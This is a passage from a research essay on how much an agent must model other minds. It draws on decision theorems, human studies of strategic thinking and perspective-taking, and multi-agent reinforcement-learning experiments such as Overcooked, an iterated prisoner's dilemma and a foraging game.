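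Even perfect knowledge of how someone responds to each action leaves some questions about him unanswered. Suppose the assistant can propose one hour a day to the lawyer, ten or eleven o'clock, and he accepts each with probability one half. He may have exactly one of the two hours free every day, or he may have both free on half the days and neither on the others. The assistant's records would look the same in both cases. But when he refuses ten o'clock, he would have accepted eleven in the first case and not in the second. Nayebi proves that, in general, one can't answer such questions from the probabilities of what follows each action. The answers matter if the assistant has to explain why a proposal failed, but not for choosing tomorrow's proposal. If the assistant could make a second proposal on the same day, it could observe the difference and would have a reason to learn it.

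Nayebi proves a stronger claim about agents that do the same tasks. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more distinctions than the confident bets require, their memories must match up to a relabelling. In a blog post also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, he predicts that the representations of robots that become good at human tasks will correspond to ours. If so, an agent might understand people partly by consulting its own representations. But the theorem doesn't cover the many details that real agents and people remember and their tasks don't require. It also compares only agents that do the same tasks, so two assistants that schedule meetings equally well may agree about when the lawyer is free without having anything in common with the lawyer.

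### How the range of goals decides what can be left out

The theorems about leaving things out and the theorems about world models are compatible because they assume different goals. Dong and colleagues measure an agent by a single reward, while Richens and colleagues require success at many goals. The rock-paper-scissors opponent shows what happens in between:

| What the player has to do | What it has to know about the opponent |
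|---|---|
| Average at least 0 | Nothing |
| Pick the best single move to repeat | Which move does best against his frequencies |
| Accept or refuse bets on a randomly chosen round, at any odds | His frequencies |
| Accept or refuse bets on any sequence of his moves | The probability of every sequence, including any cycle |
| Accept or refuse bets on how he would respond to any series of moves | How his moves depend on the player's |
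| Accept or refuse bets on why he made a move | His reasons |

Only the last task requires knowledge of his reasons themselves, and nobody could settle those bets without some way of finding them out.

The service station shows the same change in a single agent. When profit was its only goal, one bit was enough. Now suppose the agent also has to bet on whether a new customer will arrive as soon as the present one leaves. The probability is 1 if the last dozen customers all got fast service and about 0.1 if one of them had to wait. The agent's one bit records only that a customer is present in both cases, so its average regret is at least 0.44 when the two are equally likely. To do better, it has to remember something about its recent service. It still needs only the part of its own record that affects whether customers come, not a model of what they think or how they talk to each other.

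An assistant that only schedules meetings is more like the station with one goal. A general-purpose assistant may have to persuade the lawyer, choose him a present, warn him of a mistake and guess how he would vote on a proposal, which all depend on different facts about him. The assistant can merge two models of him only if they lead to equally good decisions on all these tasks. The more varied the tasks, the fewer models it can merge, just as a larger set of value functions makes fewer world models equivalent.

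An assistant with an average regret of 1% could fail completely at a kind of task that makes up only 1% of its work, so it might schedule ordinary meetings almost perfectly and know nothing about how the lawyer behaves in an emergency. The theorems describe what a successful agent must have learned, but not whether training will produce such an agent. In practice, networks form models of their partners only under some conditions, which the section on agents trained in games describes.

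Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If people are too complicated for an agent to learn how they would respond to everything it might do, no amount of training will make it good at every goal that involves them. It can still be good at the goals it gets if it remembers the facts about people that those goals depend on. But an agent that doesn't know its future goals can't be sure which facts those are.

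## How much people model each other

People face much the same problem as the scheduling assistant, since the minds around them are as complicated as their own. They still run companies, raise children and usually arrive at meetings on time. We can get some idea of what an agent can achieve with a coarse model by looking at what people know about each other when they do these things.

### How many steps ahead people think

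When two agents try to predict each other, the reasoning can go on forever. The guessing game shows where people stop. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone else picks 100, a player should not guess more than 67. If everyone realises this, nobody should guess more than about 45. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

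In real groups the average is usually between 20 and 35, according to Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. They explain this with a model in which players differ in how many steps they think. Zero-step players pick at random. One-step players assume that everyone else picks at random, so they expect an average of 50 and guess 33. Two-step players assume that the others are a mixture of zero-step and one-step players, and so on. Each player knows the relative numbers of shallower thinkers but believes that nobody else thinks as far as they do. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its mean. With a mean of 1.5, the model predicts:

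| Steps | Share of players | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 |
| 5 or more | 2% | about 22.4 |

For example, two-step players think that 40% of the others are zero-step and 60% are one-step. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guess two thirds of that.

The average of all the guesses is about 33.5, so the winning number, two-thirds of that, is about 22.3. A three-step player misses it by less than two and would gain very little by thinking further. A player who reasons to the equilibrium of zero misses it by 22. To win, a player needs a rough idea of how far other people think, and one who assumes they reason perfectly does worse than one who assumes they pick at random.

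Camerer and colleagues estimated the mean number of steps in 24 data sets from guessing games. The estimates they list have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, although the paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median. They range from 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds to 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Sixty estimates from other kinds of games have a median of 1.55.

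These numbers partly reflect how hard people try. In one version of the game, the estimate was about twice as high when the stakes were $4 a round instead of $1. Asking players to state what they expect others to do sometimes raises the estimate too. When the same group plays repeatedly, the average guess moves close to 0, but players can lower their guesses by looking at the last result, without thinking further ahead.

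Choices are only indirect evidence of thinking, since people might guess 27 for different reasons. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) tested the model's central assumption more directly by asking some participants to predict how others had played. The predictors often expected a few players to use a naive strategy and others to play the best response to it, much as the model assumes. But the model failed in three of the games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, where many players chose the equilibrium even though no number of steps of reasoning leads to it.

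Shallow reasoning can also coordinate a crowd. In a market entry game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise. Staying out earns 0.5. Suppose there is room for 30% of the players. Zero-step players enter half the time. One-step players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out. Two-step players expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Players who think further expect too many entrants and stay out. If players average 1.5 steps of thinking, about 36% enter. With room for 70%, about 64% enter.

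In experiments too, the number of people who enter closely follows the size of the market, with slightly too many entering small markets and too few entering large ones, even though the players can't communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of his own pilot experiments that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the model, this happens because players who think one step further enter markets that the others leave underfilled.

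### How accurately people read each other

These games are played between strangers, and people might know much more about those they live and work with. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues studied "empathic accuracy" by filming pairs of people in conversation. Each person then watched the recording and noted what they had been thinking or feeling at particular moments, and the other person tried to guess. According to *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), people in such studies routinely do better than chance but far from perfectly.

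Eyal and colleagues tested whether people judge others more accurately when they imagine themselves in the other person's place. About two thirds of the 336 people they surveyed expected this to help. In the first 15 experiments, participants did tasks such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face, telling real smiles from fake ones, or spotting lies. Those told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than those who got no such instruction. In nine further experiments, most of them about the tastes and opinions of partners or strangers, the instruction made no reliable difference.

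A final experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get about three of the 20 exactly right.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
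| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Imagining their partner's perspective did not significantly reduce the number of answers people predicted exactly, but it made their predictions further off on average. Asking their partner for five minutes improved predictions more than ten years together had, though only for the statements the couple discussed. The predictors barely noticed the improvement, since their estimates of their own scores rose much less than the scores did.

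The experiment doesn't show that theory of mind is useless. Predictors with no special instructions were already thinking about their partners, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the real answers, so they had a fair idea of what their partners agreed with. Asking may also have changed some opinions, because couples who discussed every statement gave more similar answers than couples who discussed none. The statements came from a consumer survey, so a wrong prediction would rarely matter at home, and these couples had stayed together without an accurate model of each other's views on such things.

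Eyal and colleagues also cite a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming their spouses agreed with them about everything. This assumption takes very little effort, and it works because couples tend to have similar beliefs.

### When people ignore what they know

People sometimes fail to use even what they know about another person's view. In an experiment by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr (2003), a "director" told a participant how to move objects around a grid of sixteen cells. The participant knew that the director couldn't see into some of the cells. One of these cells might contain a roll of tape, while both people could see a cassette tape elsewhere in the grid. If the director said to move the tape, she had to mean the cassette.

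Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report that 71% of the participants tried to move the hidden object at least once in four such trials. Across all trials, it happened 30% of the time. When the hidden object didn't fit the instruction, nobody tried to move it. Keysar and his colleagues also tried having participants put the object in a bag themselves, having them practise as the director, and giving the director a false belief about the hidden object. None of these reduced the errors, according to Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*

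Wang and colleagues suspected that people know what the director can see but don't work out what this implies about her words. They told all 68 participants in their first experiment to take her view into account, and also gave some of them a worked example. In the example, the director asks for the short torch. She can't mean the shortest one, because she can't see it, so she must mean the middle one. The example greatly reduced errors. In a second experiment, explaining which torch she must mean helped on its own, but explaining which one she couldn't mean had no significant effect. So people can make the inference but often don't without a prompt.

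Hawkins and Goodman propose that many of the errors are reasonable. The director in the original experiment was working with the researchers and used scripted instructions. A helpful director who knows that some objects are out of her sight would say "the cassette tape". They ran the experiment online with 17 pairs using the original script and 32 pairs whose directors chose their own words. With the script, 93% of participants made at least one error, and errors occurred in 43% of trials. Without it, the figures fell to 61% and 24%. Independent judges found that the scripted words fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the directors' own words fitted the intended one much better. A participant who reaches for the roll of tape may therefore be making an assumption about the director's mind, namely that she is trying to be clear.

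This led to a theory of how two people divide the work of understanding each other. Suppose the director can see one brush. She thinks there is a one in three chance that a cell hidden from her contains another brush, and a one in twelve chance that it contains another round one like hers. If the listener chooses at random between objects that fit the description, the choice will be wrong 17% of the time when she says "the brush" but only 4% of the time when she says "the round brush". Because the extra word makes a mistake less likely, the listener can spend less effort working out what she can see. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, model each person as weighing the expected gain in accuracy from considering the other's perspective against the effort it takes. In their simulations, the best amount of perspective-taking was between none and full.

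Their experiments support this. Directors gave more informative descriptions when they could not see some of the cells. Listeners paired with a scripted director made fewer errors as the experiment went on, as we would expect if they learned that she was not doing her share.

How often people make these errors depends heavily on the task. In a 1977 communication game in which pairs had to arrange drawings without seeing each other, adults "made virtually no errors on their very first try" (quoted in Rubio Fernandez, 2017). *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others* argues that the evidence from adults weighs against the idea that people always start from their own view and then correct it. The errors don't seem peculiar to one culture, since *Perspective-taking across cultures* found Taiwanese participants as egocentric as British ones. People do equally well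 when a camera takes the director's place, so success doesn't always involve thinking about a mind.

### Partial models

Drawing on this research, Roth, Marsella and Barsalou argue more broadly in *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind* (2022) that people use theory of mind very selectively. They say computational models often assume that people build rich models of each other all the time, which would be impossible in a world as complex as ours. In their own experiment, sixty people watched a character search a maze for a book and predicted which way it would turn. Those who had seen where the book was tended to predict that the character would go towards it, although the character didn't know where it was. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.101), so the experiment adds little support for their argument.

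The criticism applies to some uses of these models more than others. A model of planning in reverse, like the one by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, can correctly describe what people infer when an experimenter asks them about someone's beliefs. That doesn't mean people make the same inferences every time they pass someone in a corridor.

There are simpler options between a full account of someone's beliefs and none. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly) describes how someone could track what others see, know and believe, within limits, without representing beliefs as such. For instance, the assistant could record which version of the invitation each person last opened. If the meeting has moved and the trainee has only opened the old invitation, the assistant can predict that she will go to the wrong room. It has then tracked a false belief using a name and a room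 number. The prediction will be wrong if the sales manager told her about the change at lunch.

People seem to simplify in a similar way when they plan. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) had people navigate mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that a good plan had to take into account. The mazes contained no other agents, but Pynadath and Marsella proposed the same principle for models of others, which is to keep only the differences that affect the decision.

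### What people use instead

Instead of modelling someone, a person can ask them. *Through a looking glass darkly* calls this the most widely effective way to understand another person more accurately, because it avoids inference. Asking works only if the other person knows the answer and is willing to give it. Eyal and colleagues point out that people are often wrong about the causes of their own thoughts, and that their answers are less reliable when they feel pressure to say the right thing. The assistant can ask the lawyer what times he is free, but he may not admit that he thinks the meeting is a waste of time.

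People also volunteer information that others would otherwise have to work out. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* mentions the signs on trucks that read "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you". Drivers could in principle deduce this, but many don't, which is why the signs exist.

People can use roles and habits to predict what others will do, even others they have barely met. A new employee can expect the accountant to want receipts and to be busy at the end of the financial year, without knowing anything else about him. If the sales manager always has coffee at eleven, his colleagues can find him then without knowing why he likes coffee.

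Norms help more, because they give people a reason to be predictable. When the assistant and the engineer chose among ten hours at random, they matched a tenth of the time. If the company always holds its meetings at ten o'clock, they match every time and neither has to think about the other. This still takes effort, because the engineer has to arrange his mornings around the custom, and somebody may have to complain when he doesn't.

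Following a rule also seems to be easier than taking another person's perspective. *Error rate on the director's task* reports that participants made errors in 16.7% and 10.0% of trials in two versions that required taking the director's view, and in 3.9% of trials when they followed a plain rule instead.

Norms matter most where shallow reasoning leads a group to a worse outcome. Camerer and colleagues consider a game in which each player can choose a safe option worth 0.4, for example, or a cooperative one worth 1 if everybody chooses it and 0 otherwise. A one-step player assumes that the others choose at random. With one other player, the chance that the other cooperates is one half, so cooperating is worth 0.5 on average and the one-step player cooperates. With two others, the chance that both cooperate is only a quarter, so the one-step player takes the safe option. Players who think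 further ahead make the same choices, so the model predicts that 89% cooperate in pairs and 89% play safe in groups of three. Experiments also find that larger groups end up with the worse outcome more often. An agreement or a custom could lead them to cooperate, but only if each player trusts the others to follow it.

### What human success depends on

People live and work together for years with shallow, patchy models of each other. This counts against the claim that an agent must fully model other minds to act well among them. It is weaker evidence that a coarse model would be enough for an AI agent, because people have several advantages it may lack.

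People's models of each other are less coarse than they look, because people can draw on their own minds to fill in what a simple assumption about someone leaves out. An agent built differently from people can't get this knowledge by consulting itself, so it has to learn it. The experiments on people don't show how much learning that would take.

People have also arranged their societies to suit the limits of their own minds. Job titles, office hours and contracts all reduce what one person has to know about another. An AI assistant in an office can use these too, and it can ask questions as easily as anyone. But such arrangements may be less useful to an agent that deals mainly with other AI systems, whose behavior can change with every update and which may not follow the same customs.

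Finally, most of these substitutes rely on some goodwill. A swindler learns what his victims take for granted, then behaves exactly like an honest salesman until they have paid. A human swindler can deceive only as many people as he can talk to, and he has no more mental capacity than they do for working out what each one will believe.

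## Experiments with agents trained in games

People can use their own minds to guess what a colleague is thinking, but a network trained from scratch has nothing similar to draw on when training begins. Researchers have used games to test whether such a network learns to represent other agents anyway, and whether it does better with a component designed to model them.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, describes an early system with specialised, built-in components trained to infer what was going on inside other agents. In many later designs, one network similarly learns a compact description of another agent, for instance by predicting its behaviour, and a second network uses this description to choose actions.

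In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network to do well at a cooperative game, without rewarding it for modelling anyone, and then looked inside it for information about its partners.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

The game was Overcooked, in which two agents share a kitchen and earn a reward for every soup they deliver. One task is to put ingredients in a pot, and the other is to fetch a bowl, fill it with soup and deliver it. The kitchens were at most five squares by five, so the agents could easily get in each other's way.

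The learner was a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers (here, 128) from one step to the next and updates it after every observation. Its partners could do both tasks, but each had a separate waiting time between actions for each task. These times could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, which makes 36 kinds of partner. The learner couldn't see the waiting times, but it could tell its partner which task to work on. To assign tasks well, it had to find out what each partner was good at.

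Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested the learner with partners whose waiting times were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps. It delivered more soup than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also tended to give partners the task they were faster at. The test was not very demanding, since only the waiting times of 0, 8 and 10 were new, and all three were close to ones used in training.

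The researchers used linear probes to find out what information the network stored. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict some fact, here the partner's speed at one of the tasks, from the numbers inside a network. If it succeeds, the network must contain that information in an easily readable form. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, because the learner had not yet seen its partner do anything. They became more accurate as the episode went on.

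The researchers also trained a network with the full range of partners but did not let it direct them. Probes recovered much less about the partners' speeds from this network, even less than from the one trained with a single partner. This is the main evidence for the second half of the paper's title. Similarly, an assistant has a reason to learn who writes quickly if it decides who writes the agenda, but not if it only books the room.

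A successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses the information. The probes also became more accurate over time for the network with a single training partner, which had never needed to tell partners apart. A recurrent network's memory depends on everything it has observed, so it will contain traces of a partner's speed whether or not they affect the network's choices. The main learner gave partners suitable work, which is better evidence that it used its knowledge. Its instructions may also have made its partners' skills easier to probe. If the network's memory records that it kept a partner on ingredients for a hundred steps, a probe can use that record to predict that the partner is good at ingredients.

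The researchers trained and tested the probes on different episodes with the same partners, so a probe only had to recognise a familiar partner. They also trained five networks for each kitchen and kept the best, so the results show what such a network can learn, but not how reliably it does.

The learner could update its estimate of a partner's abilities. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues waited until halfway through a 600-step episode, then replaced a partner that was fast at the first task with one that was fast at the second. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens they tested, and the learner moved its new partner to the second task. The numbers in its memory also shifted towards the pattern they had in episodes where the partner had been fast at the second task from the start. About half of the network's training episodes had included such switches,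 at unpredictable moments.

### Cooking without seeing the partner

In the most extreme version of the experiment, the learner could observe only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding, so it couldn't see its partner. The partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random instead of competently. With new partners, the learner averaged 9.43 soups an episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent network trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

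Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind learner developed an internal model of its partners. But they report only how well it played and no probe of its memory, so it may have used a simpler method. A cook can fetch an ingredient if it finds no soup in the pot and serve the soup if it finds some. This takes some memory of the last visit to the pot, but no lasting estimate of the partner's competence. The test partners were also easy to tell apart, because each acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time.

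The experiment suggests that an agent can have reason to learn about a partner even when it can't control the partner's task. These partners had just one task, so the learner could not assign them another, but whether it should prepare ingredients itself depended on whether the partner was preparing them. Learning about a partner probably matters when facts about the partner change the learner's best action, and the power to assign tasks is one reason they might.

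### Working out whom one is playing

The cooks' speeds didn't depend on what the learner did. Modeling another player is harder when it adapts to the learner while the learner adapts to it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

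With these payoffs, a player always scores 1 point less in the current round by cooperating than by defecting, and always scores 2 points more if the other player cooperates than if they defect. Against someone who reacts only to the player's last move, cooperating therefore raises the player's total score if it makes the other player more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round.

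Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple player that never learned. The simple player had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew these probabilities at random, so hardly any two simple players were alike. They didn't tell the learning agent which kind of opponent it was facing, so it had to work this out from the moves.

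The researchers tried two learning methods. In the first, a standard method called A2C, a recurrent network chooses the moves and learns from reward. In the second, which they call predictive policy improvement, a recurrent network learns to predict everything that happens in the game, including the agent's own moves, much like the self-predicting agents in Meulemans's theory. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option and estimates how many points would follow. It then picks the better option slightly more often than the network predicted it would. For example, if cooperating earns ten points more in the simulations, the odds of cooperating rise by about 10%. The researchers retrain the network on the resulting games, so that it predicts the improved behaviour, and repeat the process 30 times.

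With either method, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. They defected instead when Weis and colleagues removed the simple players, so that learning agents met only each other. They also defected when each agent was told at the start of a game whom it was facing. If the opponent was a simple player, this information included all five of that player's probabilities.

The second result is surprising because the agents had strictly more information. They were given a perfect model of every simple player, yet they did worse against each other than agents that had to guess.

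The researchers explain this in steps, which they tested separately. An agent that doesn't know whom it is playing has to adapt during the game. When they trained an agent only against simple players, it learned to identify the other player's habits and settle on a good response within the 100 rounds. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit how the first agent adapted during the game, which the researchers call extortion.

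For example, suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other player has defected. By cooperating, the other player loses 1 point now but gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next round, so it does best by always cooperating. It then averages 0.2 points a round, and the extorter averages 1.4. In the experiments, the extorter averaged less than this, about 0.9 points with predictive policy improvement and 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 1 point.

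Finally, two extorters played each other. Each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more often, and both learned to do so. In the mixed group, the simple players keep the learning agents adaptable, and other learning agents take advantage of that adaptability. When an agent's opponent is identified from the start as another learner, the agent no longer needs to adapt during the game. The opponent then gains little by trying to influence it, and both go back to defecting.

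The last step was less reliable with A2C. Depending on the random numbers used in training, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. Cooperation also depended on both learners being trained the same way, so one of these agents might do badly against an agent trained differently. Adapting quickly also carries the risk that others will exploit it. If a scheduling assistant gives up on early meetings after three refusals, the lawyer may learn to refuse three times to avoid them.

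Agents could in principle read each other's policies instead of guessing. But one network's weights are hard for another to interpret, so in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have agents write their policies as source code that a language model can interpret.

### A separate model of the opponent

None of the learners described so far had a part dedicated to modeling other agents. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) added one in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* to find out when it helps. In their game, two agents raced to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid, where walls and fog limited what they saw. An agent could see two squares in each direction in thick fog and five in thin fog. The game had two maps, a dense one with five pieces of food close together in the middle and a sparse one with seven scattered among walls.

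The opponent model is a transformer that receives the agent's last 50 observations and produces a heat map of where the opponent is probably going. The researchers train it on finished games, labeling each moment with the food that the opponent went on to reach. A second network receives the heat map together with the agent's own view and chooses the moves. When they trained both networks together from scratch, the heat map was useless at first, so the second network learned to ignore it and kept ignoring it. They therefore trained the opponent model in advance on games between simple programs.

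The maps are symmetric, so each agent's fair share is half the food if both play perfectly. Petran and Edelkamp trained the learner against a "greedy" opponent that heads for the nearest food unless it believes the learner is closer. On the sparse map, in the runs where training went well, the agent with the opponent model collected 95% of its fair share in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog. An otherwise identical agent without the heat map collected 77% and 88%. On the dense map, both collected 96% to 101% when training went well. An agent that loses a race there can find other food nearby, so the opponent's destination hardly matters.

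They then tried two opponents that the learner had not trained against. A "simple" opponent picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. A "tracker" sees through the fog and tries to reach the food nearest the learner first. The researchers also tested what happened when they replaced the heat map with zeros after training. The table gives the lead over the agent without an opponent model on the sparse map, in pieces of food per game:

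| Opponent | Fog | Lead with the heat map | Lead with the heat map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage also held against the simple opponent, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems because the opponent model had been pretrained on games that included simple opponents. Only the part that chooses moves had not been trained with them.

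Against the tracker, the advantage almost disappeared. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's destination depends on the learner itself, so predicting it doesn't give the learner the new information it would get from predicting an ordinary opponent's. Similarly, an assistant needs no elaborate model of a lawyer who avoids whatever hour it is about to propose, because it can work out his plans from its own. In thick fog, blanking the heat map still reduced the agent's food by about 0.4 pieces against the tracker, perhaps because the map showed which side the tracker was coming from.

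Blanking the heat map removed the whole lead in five of the six cases and left the agent worse off than if it had never had an opponent model. So the agent was relying on the map, most heavily in thick fog. These figures probably overstate the value of the information, because the agent had never seen an empty map in training and may have reacted badly to it.

Training with the opponent model also improved the agent's play in a way that had little to do with knowing where the opponent was going. In the runs above, the learner revised its estimates using the rewards of the next three steps. When it used only one step, training without the opponent model often failed. On the sparse map in thin fog, all three such runs ended at 37% to 46% of a fair share, while training with the opponent model never collapsed. When each agent played the greedy opponent in thin fog, the one with the model collected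 1.50 more pieces of food than the one without it, and it kept 0.84 of this lead when its heat map was blanked.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent without the model, because the heat map summarises the last 50 observations and that agent didn't receive them in any form. Petran and Edelkamp also gave both agents a map of where they believed the food and the opponent to be. When each agent then played the greedy opponent, the agent with the opponent model had a smaller average lead over the other, down from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog and from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. Much of the apparent benefit of inferring goals therefore came from remembering positions. They ran each configuration only three times, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

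### Understanding others by analogy

The opponent model in the foraging game learned from recordings of other agents. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for agents that act as a team without sending each other messages. Each agent learns to understand itself first. The design has the most elaborate explicit model of others among these systems.

Each agent first trains alone. It learns a world model that predicts how its beliefs and rewards will change if it takes a given action in pursuit of a given goal. It also learns to infer the goal and beliefs that produced its own actions. It can check these inferences by comparing the inferred goal with its actual goal and by testing whether the inferred goal and beliefs would have led to the same actions.

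In a team, the agent applies the same backward reasoning to its teammates' actions, inferring their goals from what its own goal would have been if it had acted that way. It then predicts their next moves, combines its estimates of everyone's beliefs into one summary, and plans by simulating possible futures.

This gives an artificial agent something like people's ability to understand others by consulting their own minds, and it has the same weakness. A theorem in the paper shows that the method identifies a teammate's goal correctly if the difference between how the teammate acts and how the agent would have acted in the teammate's place is less than half the gap between the behaviours that different goals would produce. An assistant that is never afraid to refuse a meeting would still misread the frightened trainee. Watching her for longer wouldn't necessarily help, because the mismatch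 in the theorem is the total over all the steps observed.

Wang and her colleagues tested MetaMind on battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. They compared it with several other systems on 13 maps. Unlike MetaMind, its closest rival, MARIE, pools the agents' information during training. MetaMind won more often on nine maps and MARIE on four. The largest gap was on a map where three units fight five, which MetaMind won 80.4% of the time and MARIE 72.4%.

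It is unclear how much of this success comes from understanding teammates. On that map, all the agents had the same kind of goal, so working out which goal a teammate had could not have helped, though inferring its beliefs might have. On the three maps where teammates had different kinds of goals, MetaMind's lead was only 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The paper doesn't report a test of MetaMind without the theory-of-mind part, which would have been the most direct way to measure what that part contributes.

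The better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers replaced one member of a team that had trained together with an agent from a different training run. Wang and colleagues took the median win rate on each of eight maps and report an average of 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE. MARIE's agents had probably developed habits that only their own teammates understood. A third system, whose agents communicate with signals they invent during training, also broke down, because the newcomer used different signals. MetaMind adjusted its model using short records of the newcomer's actions, so the test shows that the whole system adapts well, but not that the explicit model of others is the reason.

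MetaMind also needs to see what its teammates are doing, and it assumes that everyone's goals come from a set it already knows. According to its paper, it may fail when there are opponents or a large or growing number of unknown goals. Goals also took longer to identify when there were more of them. A version trained on all 13 maps needed 12.3 steps on average, compared with 5.3 for versions trained on a single map.

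### How diversity, memory and stakes shape what an agent models

A learner that always has the same partner can treat that partner's habits as a fixed part of its environment, so it doesn't need a way to find out what a partner is like. In both Overcooked and the prisoner's dilemma, learners did better when they had met many different players in training. The same would probably apply to a scheduling assistant. If it had learned its job with the same five people, it might serve them very well but not know how to work with a replacement when one of them left.

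Training with diverse partners or players helps a network little if it has no memory. A partner's speed or a player's habits show only over several steps, so a network that sees just the current moment can't respond to them. The blind cook without memory delivered about one soup per episode. Memory alone was not enough either. A network with memory delivered little more than half as many soups when it had trained with one partner as when it had trained with several.

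Which differences between partners are worth learning depends on the stakes. Mon-Williams and colleagues chose a waiting time of two steps for their learner after some trial and error. When they made the learner faster, it learned to ignore its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn the game at all. With a two-step wait, the learner was competent but still needed help. Similarly, knowing the opponent's destination was valuable in the foraging game only when food was scarce.

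This fits the theorems on what an agent can leave out, which show that it only has to distinguish cases that call for different actions. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce some of these distinctions. They also suggest that improving an agent's prediction in general is an inefficient way to make it act well.

Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, compared how well a learner predicted its opponents with how well it acted. The learner played twelve small games, each with three possible moves per player, against opponents that changed their behaviour at least every 200 rounds or so. The researchers tested four methods that each keep beliefs about which of a few types of behaviour the opponent is showing. One method allowed for sudden switches between types but never revised the types themselves. It predicted the opponents' moves best in the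 period after a switch but had the highest regret, at about 208 points. The researchers' own method, which keeps revising its types as it plays, predicted less well but had a regret of 163.

The telephone game with the lawyer shows how this can happen. Suppose he is at his desk in the morning with probability 0.52. A forecast of 0.48 is nearly perfect but leads the assistant to call in the afternoon, while a forecast of 0.9 is badly wrong but leads it to call in the morning, which is the right time. Shukla and colleagues also varied how much the opponents' behaviour changed. Small changes altered the learner's best response in only 5 of 36 cases, medium changes in 10 and large changes in 26. Tracking every small change will therefore often improve the learner's predictions without affecting its choice.

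The experiment compared complete methods, so it doesn't show exactly why one produced better actions than another. The paper also proves that a model can fit everything the learner has seen and still adapt badly later, because the learner, like Kalai and Lehrer's players, learns only about situations that arise.

### How much of a mind these agents had to model

There was very little to learn about the other agents in these games. In the main Overcooked experiment, training partners differed only in two waiting times with six possible values each, or about five bits of information, and the learner had 128 numbers to store this. Each of the simple players in the prisoner's dilemma was defined by five probabilities, and in the foraging game the opponent was heading for one of at most seven pieces of food.

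The experiments therefore show that a general-purpose network can learn to represent others when it has ample capacity to do so. They don't test Sutton's situation, where the other minds are at least as complicated as the learner. The Overcooked partners contained neural networks, but these were the same for every partner, and the partners differed only in how fast they acted. The learner could succeed by learning the speeds, and nobody tested whether it had learned anything about how its partners chose their moves. Partners with the same speeds but different internal workings could be behaviourally equivalent.

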